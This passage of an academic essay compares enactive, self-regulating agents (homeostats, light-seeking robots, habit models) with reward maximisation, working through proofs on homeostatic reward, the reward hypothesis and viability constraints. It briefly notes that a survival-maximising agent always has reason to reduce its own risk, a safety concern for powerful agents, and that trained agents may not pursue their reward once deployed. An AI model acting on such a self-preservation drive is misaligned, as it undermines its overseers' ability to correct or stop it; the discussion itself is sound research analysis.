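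The phrase "at some level of description" makes some cases hard to classify. The robot EcoBot-II runs on fuel cells in which microbes convert biomass into electricity. It does not produce itself, but if it could find all its own biomass, its foraging and energy production would depend on each other. Froese and Ziemke suggest that this pattern of activity, though not the robot, might then count as autonomous. They admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract domain. Until somebody does, engineers cannot use the autonomy principle as a reliable test, because an analyst could keep searching for a level of description at which almost any feedback loop passes.

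### Where a language-model agent belongs

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry to large language models. They also consider the additions that turn a model into an "agent": longer memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and interaction with other models. Their analysis helps to place such an agent in the Type I and II classification, although they do not use it themselves.

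A bare model that answers a single prompt is close to Type Ia. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error messages, edits the program and runs it again, so its actions shape what it receives next. This makes it Type Ib if reading and writing text count as sensing and moving. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense. If the agent also condenses its notes as its working memory fills up, it adjusts its interaction to stay within a limit that engineers set. It then arguably qualifies as Type Ic, on the weak reading of the adaptivity principle.

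A language model does not belong in Type II. Barandiaran and Almendros find that it fails on individuality, because people keep it in existence and the hardware does not depend on any processing taking place. It fails on normativity because it is not precarious and its standards come from a training objective outside its own operation. It partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, since it feeds its output back in as input and can steer what it does next. They also argue that models never recognise their mistakes unless prompted, but they note that developers have built self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which weakens that evidence. Even so, a model that checks its work unprompted still applies standards it acquired in training.

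Sensorimotor autonomy, the wider notion based on habits, does not change this result. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that a habit sustains itself when the processes that enable it depend on its regular performance. A language model's trained parameters do not change during use, whether or not it performs a given behaviour. Long-term memory is a harder case, because an agent's notes can lead it to repeat a behaviour and write more notes of the same kind. But the notes would not decay if the agent stopped, so the pattern is not precarious.

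### Simulating autonomy and having it

The Type II examples in the table are all simulations. Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing. They treat simulations as tools for working out what a theory implies, in contrast to laboratory chemistry, which deals with actual instances.

One objection to the idea is that when Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell dies, the computer runs on as before. Its memory holds a broken cell as easily as an intact one, and the researcher can restore a saved copy. In the idea's favour, the autonomy principle requires self-generation only at *some* level of description, and the membrane and repair molecules do depend on each other within the simulated space. When a real cell dies, most of its molecules also remain but their organisation is lost, as it is in the simulation.

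The disagreement therefore depends on what makes a system precarious. A real cell's membrane decays physically, and the cell has to do physical work to maintain it. The simulated membrane decays because the program has a decay rule, and the computer does the work of updating both the cell and its surroundings. If the programmer deleted that rule, the membrane would never need repair. As worded, the autonomy principle could apply to a simulated cell, but Jonas's argument, on which the principle rests, gives little reason to think that the simulated cell has anything at stake.

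Villalobos and Dewhurst (2018), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, defend computers in another way, by considering the physical machine itself rather than a cell simulated on it. Their example is a physical Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. They argue that it satisfies two classical enactive criteria for autonomy, operational closure (its processes form a loop of mutual dependence) and structural determinism (its own structure determines how it changes). This challenges the assumption that computation and autonomy exclude each other. But constitutive autonomy also requires precariousness, which ordinary computers would still lack, and they only briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine.

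### From explaining minds to building products

Froese and Ziemke adopted embodied AI's motto, "understanding by building". Their main question was how to build systems that help explain life and mind, though they hoped the results would also make machines more flexible and robust. They accept that Type Ia systems are useful but set them aside because they reveal little about natural cognition. A scientific model can also be valuable when it captures only part of an organism or fails in an instructive way, whereas a product has to work.

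Some requirements of the autonomy principle would be a liability in a product. Froese and Ziemke concede that engineers do not want artefacts to fall apart when the power runs out. The two researchers also want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent, which would then have its own goals. The principle thus concerns the agent's norm and does nothing to make that norm match the designers' success criterion.

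The weak reading of the adaptivity principle is much easier to adopt, because an engineer can choose a viability constraint and build a system that regulates its interaction to satisfy it. But the argument that meaning requires self-production does not support this design, since the system does not produce itself. The engineer has to justify the design by its results, such as better recovery from faults.

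The frame problem also used to give engineers a strong reason to pursue autonomy. As recently as 2022, Kiverstein and colleagues wrote that sensitivity to what is relevant in a context had proved difficult to engineer. But Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models, which are Type I systems, have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them. An enactivist can reply that nothing is relevant *to* the model. This reply preserves the claim about natural minds, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to build a system that produces itself if they only need it to respond to what is relevant.

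## Robots and simulations built to regulate themselves

No machine yet produces itself in the way the autonomy principle requires, but engineers have built systems that meet the weak reading of the adaptivity principle since the mid-twentieth century. Most are very small, and nearly all exist only as simulations. Their successes and failures give some idea of what regulation can do for an agent that receives no reward.

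### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), wanted to explain how behaviour becomes adaptive. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it or spit at it, but an adult cat sits where the heat is moderate and moves closer when the fire burns low. Ashby asked how a machine governed by fixed physical laws could develop adaptive behaviour in the same way.

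His answer starts from *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits for the animal to live. Two feedback loops protect them. In the fast loop, the animal and its environment act on each other. The slow loop steps in only when an essential variable crosses a limit, and abruptly changes how the animal reacts. It keeps making such changes until one brings the variable back within its limits. Ashby called a system with these two loops *ultrastable*.

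To demonstrate the idea, Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical device with four connected units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet and sent the other units a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position. These deviations were the essential variables, with limits of 45° on either side. When a magnet swung past its limit, a switch on that unit picked one of 25 random settings, which changed how the incoming currents affected the magnet. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. As Williams recounts in a doctoral thesis on homeostatic systems, the device kept changing its settings until all four magnets settled within their limits, and it settled again after someone displaced a magnet by hand.

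Nothing guides the switch towards a setting that works, but the search is still much faster than trying whole combinations, because a unit that is within its limits keeps its setting. Suppose a fifth of each unit's settings work, whatever the other units do. The device would need 5⁴ = 625 attempts on average if every failure reset all four units, but about ten if only the failing units reset. In a real homeostat, the units affect one another, so a change in one can push another past its limit and undo some of the progress.

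Williams simulated the homeostat to study these effects, requiring each unit to keep its output between 0.4 and 0.6. In some simulations, a unit outside this range got new random strengths for its incoming connections. In others, it got a new random rule for turning input into output. Williams ran 1,000 homeostats of each type. Those that changed their rules were almost certain to be stable after about 30 steps. In those that changed their connections, some units never reached the range because their fixed rules could not produce an output within it for any input. Larger networks and narrower ranges made it harder for a whole network to settle.

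Williams then tested whether a homeostat could perform a task set by its designer. One unit had to give an output between 0.7 and 0.8 when an external signal was high, and between 0.2 and 0.3 when it was low. An output outside the required range set off random changes in that unit, just as leaving the permitted range did in the others. The designer's success criterion thus became part of the viability constraint. The homeostat learned the task when the output unit received the signal directly, but the task was extremely difficult when the signal had to pass through the other units, because homeostatic units work by cancelling disturbances, and the signal was a disturbance to them.

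### Di Paolo's light-seeking robot

People who wear goggles that distort their vision move clumsily at first but eventually adapt. The psychologist James Taylor used Ashby's theory to explain this in 1962. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) created a minimal version of the goggles experiment with a simulated robot. The robot had a light sensor on each side and had to approach a series of lights that appeared one after another.

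Each neuron in the robot's network had a permitted range of firing rates. A rule adjusted a neuron's incoming connections only when it fired too much or too little, and stopped once the neuron was back in range. Artificial evolution set the rules, selecting robots for both approaching lights and keeping their neurons in range.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, a change they had not experienced during evolution. The robots could no longer approach lights, and in most cases this drove neurons out of their range, so the connections began to change. Froese and Ziemke report that some of the robots regained the ability, though Di Paolo notes that they did so only after long periods of failure. Robots also eventually recovered after drastic changes to how strongly their sensors and motors responded.

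Recovery was not guaranteed, since neurons can regain their range while the robot still avoids the light. The robot recovered only if evolution had happened to link moderate firing with successful light-seeking. Stolting and Beer (2025) raise a similar problem for real nervous systems in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*. A comparable mechanism keeps average activity moderate in these systems, but they point out that behaviour often requires more than that. Suppose a two-legged robot has one neuron driving each leg. It walks if the neurons fire alternately and falls over if they fire together, but each neuron's average activity is the same in both cases. A rule that depends only on averages would not correct the fall.

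Researchers have tried to strengthen the link. *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2008) presents a version that uses the network's own activity when no sensory input arrives. Di Paolo also built a robot whose essential variable was the charge of a battery. The battery charged when the robot successfully approached lights, and when the charge fell too low, the rules connecting the sensors to the motors changed. This arrangement is better because the charge cannot recover unless the behaviour does. According to Williams, the robot coped with swapped sensors, even when they were swapped repeatedly. But adaptation could take very long, and the robot was not guaranteed to keep what it had gained. The designer also chose the link between light and charge.

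### How fast a robot recovers

Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed recovery closely in a simulated robot with only three neurons. Its two light sensors swapped sides every 250 seconds during a life of 15,000 seconds. Evolution chose among four rules for each connection. One of them changes the connection's strength, w, by

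Δw = δ · η · p · z₁ · z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of the two connected neurons, η is a rate set by evolution, and δ keeps the connection's strength within its limits. The regulation comes from p, which is zero while the receiving neuron's activation is between −2 and 2, so Δw is zero and the connection does not change.

The team ran the best evolved robot 10,000 times. With its sensors in the normal position, it approached lights reliably throughout its life. When the sensors first swapped, it kept turning in circles and barely moved towards the light. Its score with swapped sensors then rose steadily from near zero over about 10,000 seconds, half of them spent with the sensors in the normal position. By the end it reached the light in both conditions. Its neurons now stayed in range when the sensors swapped, so it could switch between its two ways of behaving without leaving that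 range.

However, evolution had selected for this pattern, because the fitness score favoured robots that failed with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and succeeded in the second. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Di Paolo's of how well regulation copes with unforeseen disturbances.

Both experiments used a single number as the training objective. Santos and colleagues evolved 36 parameters in a population of 100 robots. They scored each robot on how well it approached lights and how rarely its neurons left their range, using the worst of its eight trials. The robots never received this score. While running, they changed their connections only when a neuron's activity left its range. Maximising a score therefore produced robots that don't maximise anything themselves, as it did with Beer's circle-catching agent.

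### Robots that regulate what they sense

Di Paolo's robot regulates its coupling by changing how it responds to its sensors. Froese and Ziemke describe a simulated robot, evolved by Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami, that could also switch its sensory input on and off through a "gate" neuron. The robot had to approach or avoid lights according to their frequency. Its internal activity and surroundings in turn affected the gate, and the robot used this loop to keep its behaviour coherent during the task. This design fits the earlier definition of interactional asymmetry well, since the robot's own state changes the conditions under which the environment influences it.

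By contrast, Froese and Ziemke do not count a pole-balancing robot as self-regulating. Evolution had adjusted its angle sensor, which made good solutions easier to evolve, but the adjustment stayed fixed during the robot's life.

Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey simulated a robot that had to learn whether food lay up or down a temperature gradient, and could reverse what it had learned when the conditions changed. It did this without a gate or changing connections, largely because its slowest neuron had evolved to track which kind of environment it was in. Such flexibility therefore does not require neurons with a permitted range. Evolution had selected both this robot and Iizuka and Ikegami's for the adjustments they made, so unlike Di Paolo's, neither faced an unfamiliar disruption.

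### Habits that sustain themselves

A designer or a fitness score determined what counted as success for all these robots. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits themselves could be autonomous, and not just the organisms that have them. If so, a habit might supply a norm that no designer wrote.

Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran modelled this possibility in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). Their model is like a map on which each point combines what a robot senses with what its motors are doing. As the robot behaves, its state moves across the map and leaves markers that record the direction it was moving. When the state later comes near a marker, the marker pushes the motors towards repeating the recorded change. Markers weaken over time and strengthen when the state passes close to them.

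Suppose a marker loses 1 unit of strength every second and gains 10 units for each second that the robot's state is close to it. The marker then lasts only if the robot's state is close to it more than a tenth of the time. A loop of movement that returns often enough keeps its markers strong, and they keep the robot in the loop. A movement that never returns to its starting point disappears because its markers fade. In one demonstration, Egbert and Barandiaran moved a simulated robot repeatedly through a simple pattern and then let the markers control it, and the robot continued the pattern.

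The environment is part of the habit, because the same motor commands would produce different sensations if the robot's surroundings changed. Events are good for the habit if they help it recur and bad if they interrupt it. This norm is less arbitrary than a range an engineer chose for a neuron, because a habit that fails to meet it disappears.

But it is a norm for the habit, and a habit can sustain itself, as nail-biting does, even though it may not suit the robot or its owner. Engineers who wanted a robot to develop a habit of cleaning floors would have to make sure that this habit formed instead of another pattern that recurs just as often. The chemist whose cells might thrive on a different food faces a similar problem. Egbert and Barandiaran also wrote the rule by which markers weaken, so the earlier doubts about whether a simulated system is really precarious apply here.

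### Agents that value interactions

Olivier Georgeon and colleagues kept numerical values but assigned them to *interactions* rather than to states of the environment. Each interaction combines something the agent tries with the result it gets, such as "step forward, succeeded" or "step forward, blocked". The agents receive no description of the environment's state.

Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, tested an enactive learner against a reinforcement learner. The enactive learner stores pairs of consecutive interactions and can combine them into longer sequences. When the first interaction in a stored pair occurs again, the agent considers attempting the second. It chooses between the candidates by their *proclivity*, the value of an interaction multiplied by the probability that it will occur. For example, Hadfi gave a successful step a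 value of 10 and a turn −0.3. If a step has succeeded 30% of the time in the present context, its proclivity is 10 × 0.3 = 3. A turn that always succeeds has a proclivity of −0.3, so the agent tries to step.

The two learners foraged separately in a maze of 8 by 10 cells. Twenty units of food appeared every 200 steps, and each trial lasted 1,000 steps. The reinforcement learner used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from taking each action in each state. Hadfi gave the two learners different values:

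| Event | Reinforcement learner | Enactive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Moving onto food | +5 | +10, as for any step |
| Moving onto an empty cell | +0.04 | +10 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −9 | −1 |
| Turning left or right | No separate value | −0.3 |

Hadfi also varied how far ahead each agent could look, measured as distance in the maze for the reinforcement learner and as the length of the sequences it could use for the enactive learner. At the shortest setting, the enactive learner scored between 50 and 60, compared with about 20 for the reinforcement learner. The enactive learner's score dropped as the sequences grew longer, and Hadfi describes its overall performance as poor. The reinforcement learner did well once its range covered most of the maze.

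Long sequences take time to carry out and evaluate, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Four basic interactions give 4² = 16 sequences of length two, but 4¹⁰, or more than a million, of length ten. The agent could get stuck in one part of the maze while working through a long sequence. Choosing at random half the time interrupted these sequences and improved its score.

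In a separate test of 15 runs, the enactive learner learned to avoid bumping into walls while still making the turns it needed to explore, which is a success for an agent with no map. But the foraging comparison cannot show which approach is better, because the two agents had different goals. The enactive learner attached no value to food and collected it only as a by-product of walking. The reinforcement learner also had information about where food had appeared, which the enactive learner lacked.

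Hadfi calls the enactive learner's values intrinsic, in contrast to the other agent's external reward. However, the programmer wrote both sets of numbers, and Hadfi says the values should in principle encode behaviour that leads to the desired goals. He also describes the enactive agent as learning to maximise these values. Attaching values to interactions is not a complete break with reinforcement learning either. Hadfi's general definition lets reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, so a designer could also reward a successful step in reinforcement learning. Georgeon's approach lets the agent learn from the results of its attempts without being told where it is, but the source of the agent's norm stays much the same.

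### Newer self-regulating systems

Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven added homeostasis to a more conventional neural network in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their network classified images of handwritten digits or clothing. Some of these images also raised or lowered the rate at which its neurons learned, so recognising an image correctly helped the network to regulate its own capacity to learn.

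Man and colleagues tested the network under *concept shift*, in which the correct labels for images change over time, so a learner has to replace old associations with new ones. The homeostatic network adapted better than ordinary networks, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This is one of the few cases where making a learner vulnerable improved its results on a familiar machine-learning task. But the benefit was specific to changing conditions, and the network still learned from labelled examples, with its designers deciding how each kind of image would affect it.

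More recent work often goes beyond homeostasis to *allostasis*, regulation that anticipates needs instead of only correcting errors after they occur. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) adds that an allostatic system may change the settings of its own regulation to suit the environment it expects. In the earlier example of the energy store, the system set off too late to reach food five steps away. An allostatic system that detected signs of scarcity could switch to setting off when its store fell to 7 units, and do so before food became that distant.

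*[Social] Allostasis* implements the idea in a small group of simulated animals. Signals modelled on hormones such as cortisol and oxytocin carry information from the environment and from other animals, and adjust how each animal regulates itself. In changing environments, these animals were better at staying viable than ones that only reacted to errors. The simulation is as modest in scale as the older robots.

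*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) is a proposal for how to build such agents, not a report of a finished one. It would give an agent a set of internal variables, such as energy, temperature and strain on its motors, each with a preferred range. The agent's reward at each step would then be

r = r_task − λc

where r_task is the reward for the task, c is a cost that grows as the internal variables leave their ranges, and λ determines how much this cost matters. The variables could also affect how much the agent explores. A robot whose condition was getting worse might become more cautious, or might search more widely if it was short of energy.

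According to the proposal, this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal damage, but the formula alone does not ensure that. With λ = 1, a course of action that brings a task reward of 10 and a damage penalty of 6 still gives the agent a net gain of 4. The designer would have to set λ high enough for the penalty to outweigh any available task reward, or add a limit that the agent may not cross for any reward. Regulation is also part of what this agent maximises, whereas the rules for changing connections in Di Paolo's robot worked without any reward.

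### The difference in scale

The regulating systems are tiny by current standards. Ashby's homeostat had four units, the largest networks in Williams's simulations had fifty, and Santos and colleagues' robot had three neurons. When Hadfi ran his maze comparison in 2018, reward-trained programs had already beaten leading human players at the board game Go. Since then, developers have combined reinforcement learning with training on vast amounts of text to produce agents that write software and carry out research tasks. The length of the tasks these agents can complete is growing rapidly, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and no system built on enactive principles does comparable work.

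The performance gap exists partly because most of the researchers who built self-regulating systems wanted to understand adaptation in animals and kept their models small enough to analyse. Nobody has trained a self-regulating agent with anything like the resources that go into a leading language model. The gap is therefore poor evidence about whether a norm based on viable ranges would limit the performance of a large system.

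This work is better evidence about training methods. When a variable leaves its range, the homeostat detects only that something is wrong and has to find a remedy by trial and error. The methods that train large neural networks use a numerical measure of error to calculate how to adjust each connection. Williams expected homeostatic adaptation to need a more directed search than random change for problems of any real complexity. Man and colleagues' network already had one, because it learned from its classification errors in the usual way. An engineer building a large agent today would probably also use a numerical training objective to make it regulate itself within a range.

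## Can every form of regulation be rewritten as reward maximisation?

If engineers can train an agent to regulate itself by giving it a numerical objective, regulation may be just one of many things that reward can express. Enactive AI would then amount to advice about which reward to choose. A short proof supports this view for homeostasis around a set point.

### Homeostasis as a source of reward

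Physiologists explain much of what animals do as the correction of deviations from *set points*, the ideal values of variables such as body temperature and blood glucose. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn which actions bring reward, but not why food is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two theories. They call the distance between an animal's internal state and its set point the *drive*, D, and define the reward at each step as the fall in drive:

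R₁ = D₀ − D₁, R₂ = D₁ − D₂, and so on.

Suppose the set point for glucose is 10 units and the animal is at 8. A meal of 2 units cuts the drive from 2 to 0, for a reward of 2. A meal of 6 units takes the animal to 14, which raises the drive to 4, for a reward of −2. So the same food can be good or bad, depending on what the animal needs.

The return is the discounted sum of these rewards:

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

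D₁ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The later deviations combine in the same way, so

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal's behaviour does not affect the starting deviation D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. The behaviour with the highest return therefore also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations. The table compares three ways of getting from a deviation of 4 to the set point.

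| Deviations | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 4, 20, 0 | −16, 20 | 2.0 | 4 |

At γ = 0.9, the animal does best by correcting the deviation early. Without discounting, all three courses return 4, because the reward lost when drive rises is regained when it later falls. The total depends only on the start and finish, so the animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

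Learning from reward also lets an agent act before a deviation occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day, the signal came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that learned from the fall in drive acquired the same response. A controller that only corrects present errors would have started warming only after its temperature dropped.

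*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) reaches a similar result without set points. It treats survival as maximising the probability of staying alive over many steps and derives, through an approximation, an objective with the same form as the return in reinforcement learning. The probability of surviving a series of steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, survival can take the form of a sum of rewards.

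However, Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only regulation in which the best behaviour minimises the total deviation. The adaptive system in the earlier energy store example did not minimise it. That system went for food only after its store had fallen from 10 units to 5, whereas a learner with a set point of 10 would have had a reason to go as soon as the store fell below 10.

The drive also combines all the animal's needs into one distance. If that distance is the sum of the deviations in food and water, a shortage of 6 units of water alone counts the same as a shortage of 3 units of each, even if a shortage of 5 units of either is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula can give extra weight to large deviations, which makes such trades less favourable but does not rule them out.

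A designer would also have to add a penalty for death. An animal that dies receives no more rewards, but neither does an animal whose drive stays constant, so a well-fed animal that a predator eats scores the same as one that stays well fed for the rest of a long life. The proof does not cover this case because it considers only courses that end at the set point.

### The conditions for reducing a goal to reward

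The reward hypothesis is much more general than Keramati and Gutkin's result, since it concerns every goal. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles whose prizes are histories. They prove that a reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. The goal cannot leave them incomparable.
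- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, a gamble with A as one of its prizes is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: an event may shrink the difference in value between two possible futures by a factor that depends only on that event, but it may not otherwise change how they compare.

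The theorem concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, and it allows the discount rate to vary from one event to another. Without the fifth condition, the other four still guarantee a reward, though it may not be Markov, because each whole history can be given a score and the reward defined as the change in score at each step. Bowling and colleagues regard this version of the hypothesis as trivially true, and note that computing such a reward may require complete memory of the past. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is also a change in a score, but that score depends only on the present internal state, so the agent has much less to keep track of.

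Some sensible-looking goals fail the conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average damage to at most 1 unit per day. Plan A delivers 2 parcels a day without damage. Plan B delivers 6 but causes 2 units of damage, which exceeds the limit, so the robot should prefer plan A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot goes out at all. Plan B then averages 3 parcels and 1 unit of damage, which is within the limit, while plan A averages 1 parcel. The robot should now prefer plan B, even though the coin toss affects both plans equally.

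In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider the narrower question of whether, in a given environment, any Markov reward favours exactly a given set of acceptable policies. One of their counterexamples has two states with two actions in each, and it is easy to recast as a regulation problem. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it can either charge its battery or work. Charging in both rooms overcharges the battery and working in both runs it flat, so the acceptable policies are to charge in one room and work in the other.

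Let c₁ and w₁ be what charging and working in the first room contribute to the return, and c₂ and w₂ the same for the second room. Then

(c₁ + w₂) + (w₁ + c₂) = (c₁ + c₂) + (w₁ + w₂)

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. Since these sums are always equal, no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

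Suppose overcharging is harmless, so the robot only has to charge in at least one room. A reward of 1 for charging ranks all three acceptable policies above working in both rooms. But it ranks charging in both rooms highest, so a robot that maximised it would never do any work. Giving the three policies equal returns would require c₁ = w₁ and c₂ = w₂, and working in both rooms would then return just as much. So any reward that ranks the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one here must also rank some of the three above others.

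Both problems disappear if the state includes the battery's charge, because the designer can then penalise a flat or overcharged battery directly. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also works because the agent learns about its internal state as well as its surroundings. Abel and colleagues' result is therefore a limit on what reward can express with a given description of the state, and a better description may remove that limit.

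Abel and colleagues found such failures in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. The proportion that no such reward could express grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient method for finding a suitable reward for a given task or showing that none exists.

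### Staying inside the limits

A viability constraint requires a system to stay inside its limits, but the system doesn't have to stay close to a set point. In some states inside the limits, failure is already unavoidable, such as when the system has four units of energy left and the food is five steps away. The *viability kernel* excludes these states. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the set of states from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for ever. In the energy store example, the kernel contains the states in which the system has more units of energy than there are steps to the food.

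The viability kernel makes "sufficiently close" in Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity more precise. To survive, a system has to act before it leaves the kernel, which may be long before it reaches the boundary of the viability set.

Inside the kernel, many policies satisfy the requirement to survive. A system with a full store of 10 units can stay at the food or walk up to four steps away and come back. Neither policy satisfies the constraint better than the other.

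Reward can express this indifference exactly. Suppose the agent receives 0 at every step and −1 if it dies. Every policy that keeps it alive returns 0 and any other policy returns less, so the best policies are exactly those that stay inside the limits. Massiani and colleagues prove that any penalty is enough when there is no other reward. If there is also a reward for a task, some finite penalty will make the agent do the task as well as it can without ever failing, and any larger penalty also works. Their proof assumes that once failure has become inevitable, it happens within a fixed time.

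The necessary penalty may be large. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf has a badly chosen reward of −1 per second on most of the shelf and +1 per second while it is falling off. With their settings, a penalty of about 4.4 for hitting the ground is enough to keep the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one second. If the fall lasted five seconds, the penalty would have to be about 295, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

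These results are consistent with Bowling and colleagues' conditions. An absolute refusal to risk death violates one of those conditions, continuity, because no gamble that includes death would be as good as mild discomfort. But the penalty only has to pick out the right behaviour in an environment where a safe option exists, not reproduce the refusal in every conceivable gamble.

The two approaches lead to different choices when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose a robot must cross a mountain by route A, with a one in a million chance of a fatal fall, or route B, with a chance of one in two million. A rule that forbids all risk rules out both routes, while under a rule that allows a risk of up to one in a thousand, both are equally good. But a robot whose only reward is −1 for a fall must prefer route B, and would prefer a route with a risk of one in four million even more. If it also has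 a task reward and the penalty for a fall is a million, it will give up as much as half a unit of task reward to switch from A to B. An agent that maximises its chance of survival always has a reason to reduce the remaining risk, which could matter for safety if the agent is powerful.

Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty can fail to make a reward-maximising agent respect a limit on risk. In their example, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky action earns a reward and then leads to failure. The designer allows the agent to choose the risky action with a probability of up to 10%. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, the agent never does. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between every probability from 0 to 100%, so it has no reason to keep to the limit.

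Maximisation can also give an agent a reason to prefer one safe state to another, which a bare viability constraint does not. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study agents that earn a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Close to a cliff, fewer actions are safe, so the agent has less room to vary what it does. In a simulated cliff environment, agents with a larger bonus kept further from the edge but took longer to reach their target. However, these agents give every action some probability, including the fatal ones. No finite penalty for failure removes this risk entirely, though a large enough penalty brings it as close to zero as the designer likes.

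### When the description becomes trivial

A proof that two objectives favour the same behaviour does not show how a system produces it. A thermostat behaves roughly as if it were minimising the gap between the room's temperature and its target, but it does not compare the long-term results of different actions. Beer's circle-catching agent came from a process that maximised a score, but the finished agent contains no such score. A standard reinforcement learner estimates the return of its options and chooses between them. All three can be described as maximising something, although their mechanisms and histories differ.

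Decision theorists often rely on the "as if" sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an agent whose preferences meet four axioms, of the same kind as Bowling and colleagues' first four, behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. This describes the pattern of its choices. The same paper treats it as a further assumption that an agent trained on a reward will seek that reward once deployed. The simulated mice that went to the corner instead of the cheese show why this assumption can fail.

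Describing behaviour as maximisation is trivial if one can choose the maximised quantity after seeing the behaviour, because the description then fits any behaviour and predicts nothing informative. A river would count as a perfect maximiser if one assigned a value of 1 to the course it takes and 0 to every other course. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point about causal models, where any part of the model counts as an optimising agent if any utility function is allowed, including one that gives every outcome the same value.

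One can also rewrite the rule that accepts any risk below one in a thousand as maximisation, by scoring each policy 1 if it keeps to the limit and 0 if it does not, and choosing a policy with the highest score. But this only restates the rule. The score is also not a return in the usual sense, because it depends on the policy's overall probability of failure, not on events the agent meets along the way.

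A maximising description is informative when it specifies the quantity in advance and makes predictions that could be wrong, as Keramati and Gutkin's theory does. Suppose an animal presses a lever for food, and the portion suddenly shrinks from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. Older models, in which the animal responds whenever it falls below its set point, predict a switch from slow, steady pressing to a faster rate. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts a short burst first, because the animal waits as long as usual, expecting a full portion, and then has to press several times to make up the shortfall. Observing the animal could therefore count for or against their model, even though both kinds of model describe regulation.

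Economists have alternatives to maximisation for similar reasons. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) represents agents by the rule they use to choose. One such rule, known as *satisficing*, is to accept anything close enough to an ideal outcome. The paper observes that two models of choice can give the same outcomes but explain the behaviour by different causes. The cause matters to an engineer because it affects what the agent does when conditions change. If a better option appears, a maximiser will switch to it, but an agent that accepts the first adequate option may never look for it.

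For the same reason, "maximises the time its neurons spend in range" is a poor description of Di Paolo's light-seeking robot. Its connections change when a neuron leaves its range, but the robot does not compare possible changes to find the one that would bring the neuron back soonest. An ideal reward maximiser might recover much faster. Keramati and Gutkin's proof concerns the *best* way to regulate, and many self-regulating systems do it badly.

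### Whose norm is it?

Even when a regulator and a reward maximiser behave identically, life-based enactivists will ask where the standard of success comes from. According to Rafiee and Sutton, a supervised learning system, which learns from examples that people have labelled, neither assesses itself nor has criteria of its own. Reinforcement learning judges behaviour over time, but by criteria from outside the system. For example, a robot whose battery runs out can learn that it left its charger too early an hour before, but its designer decided that a flat battery counts as failure.

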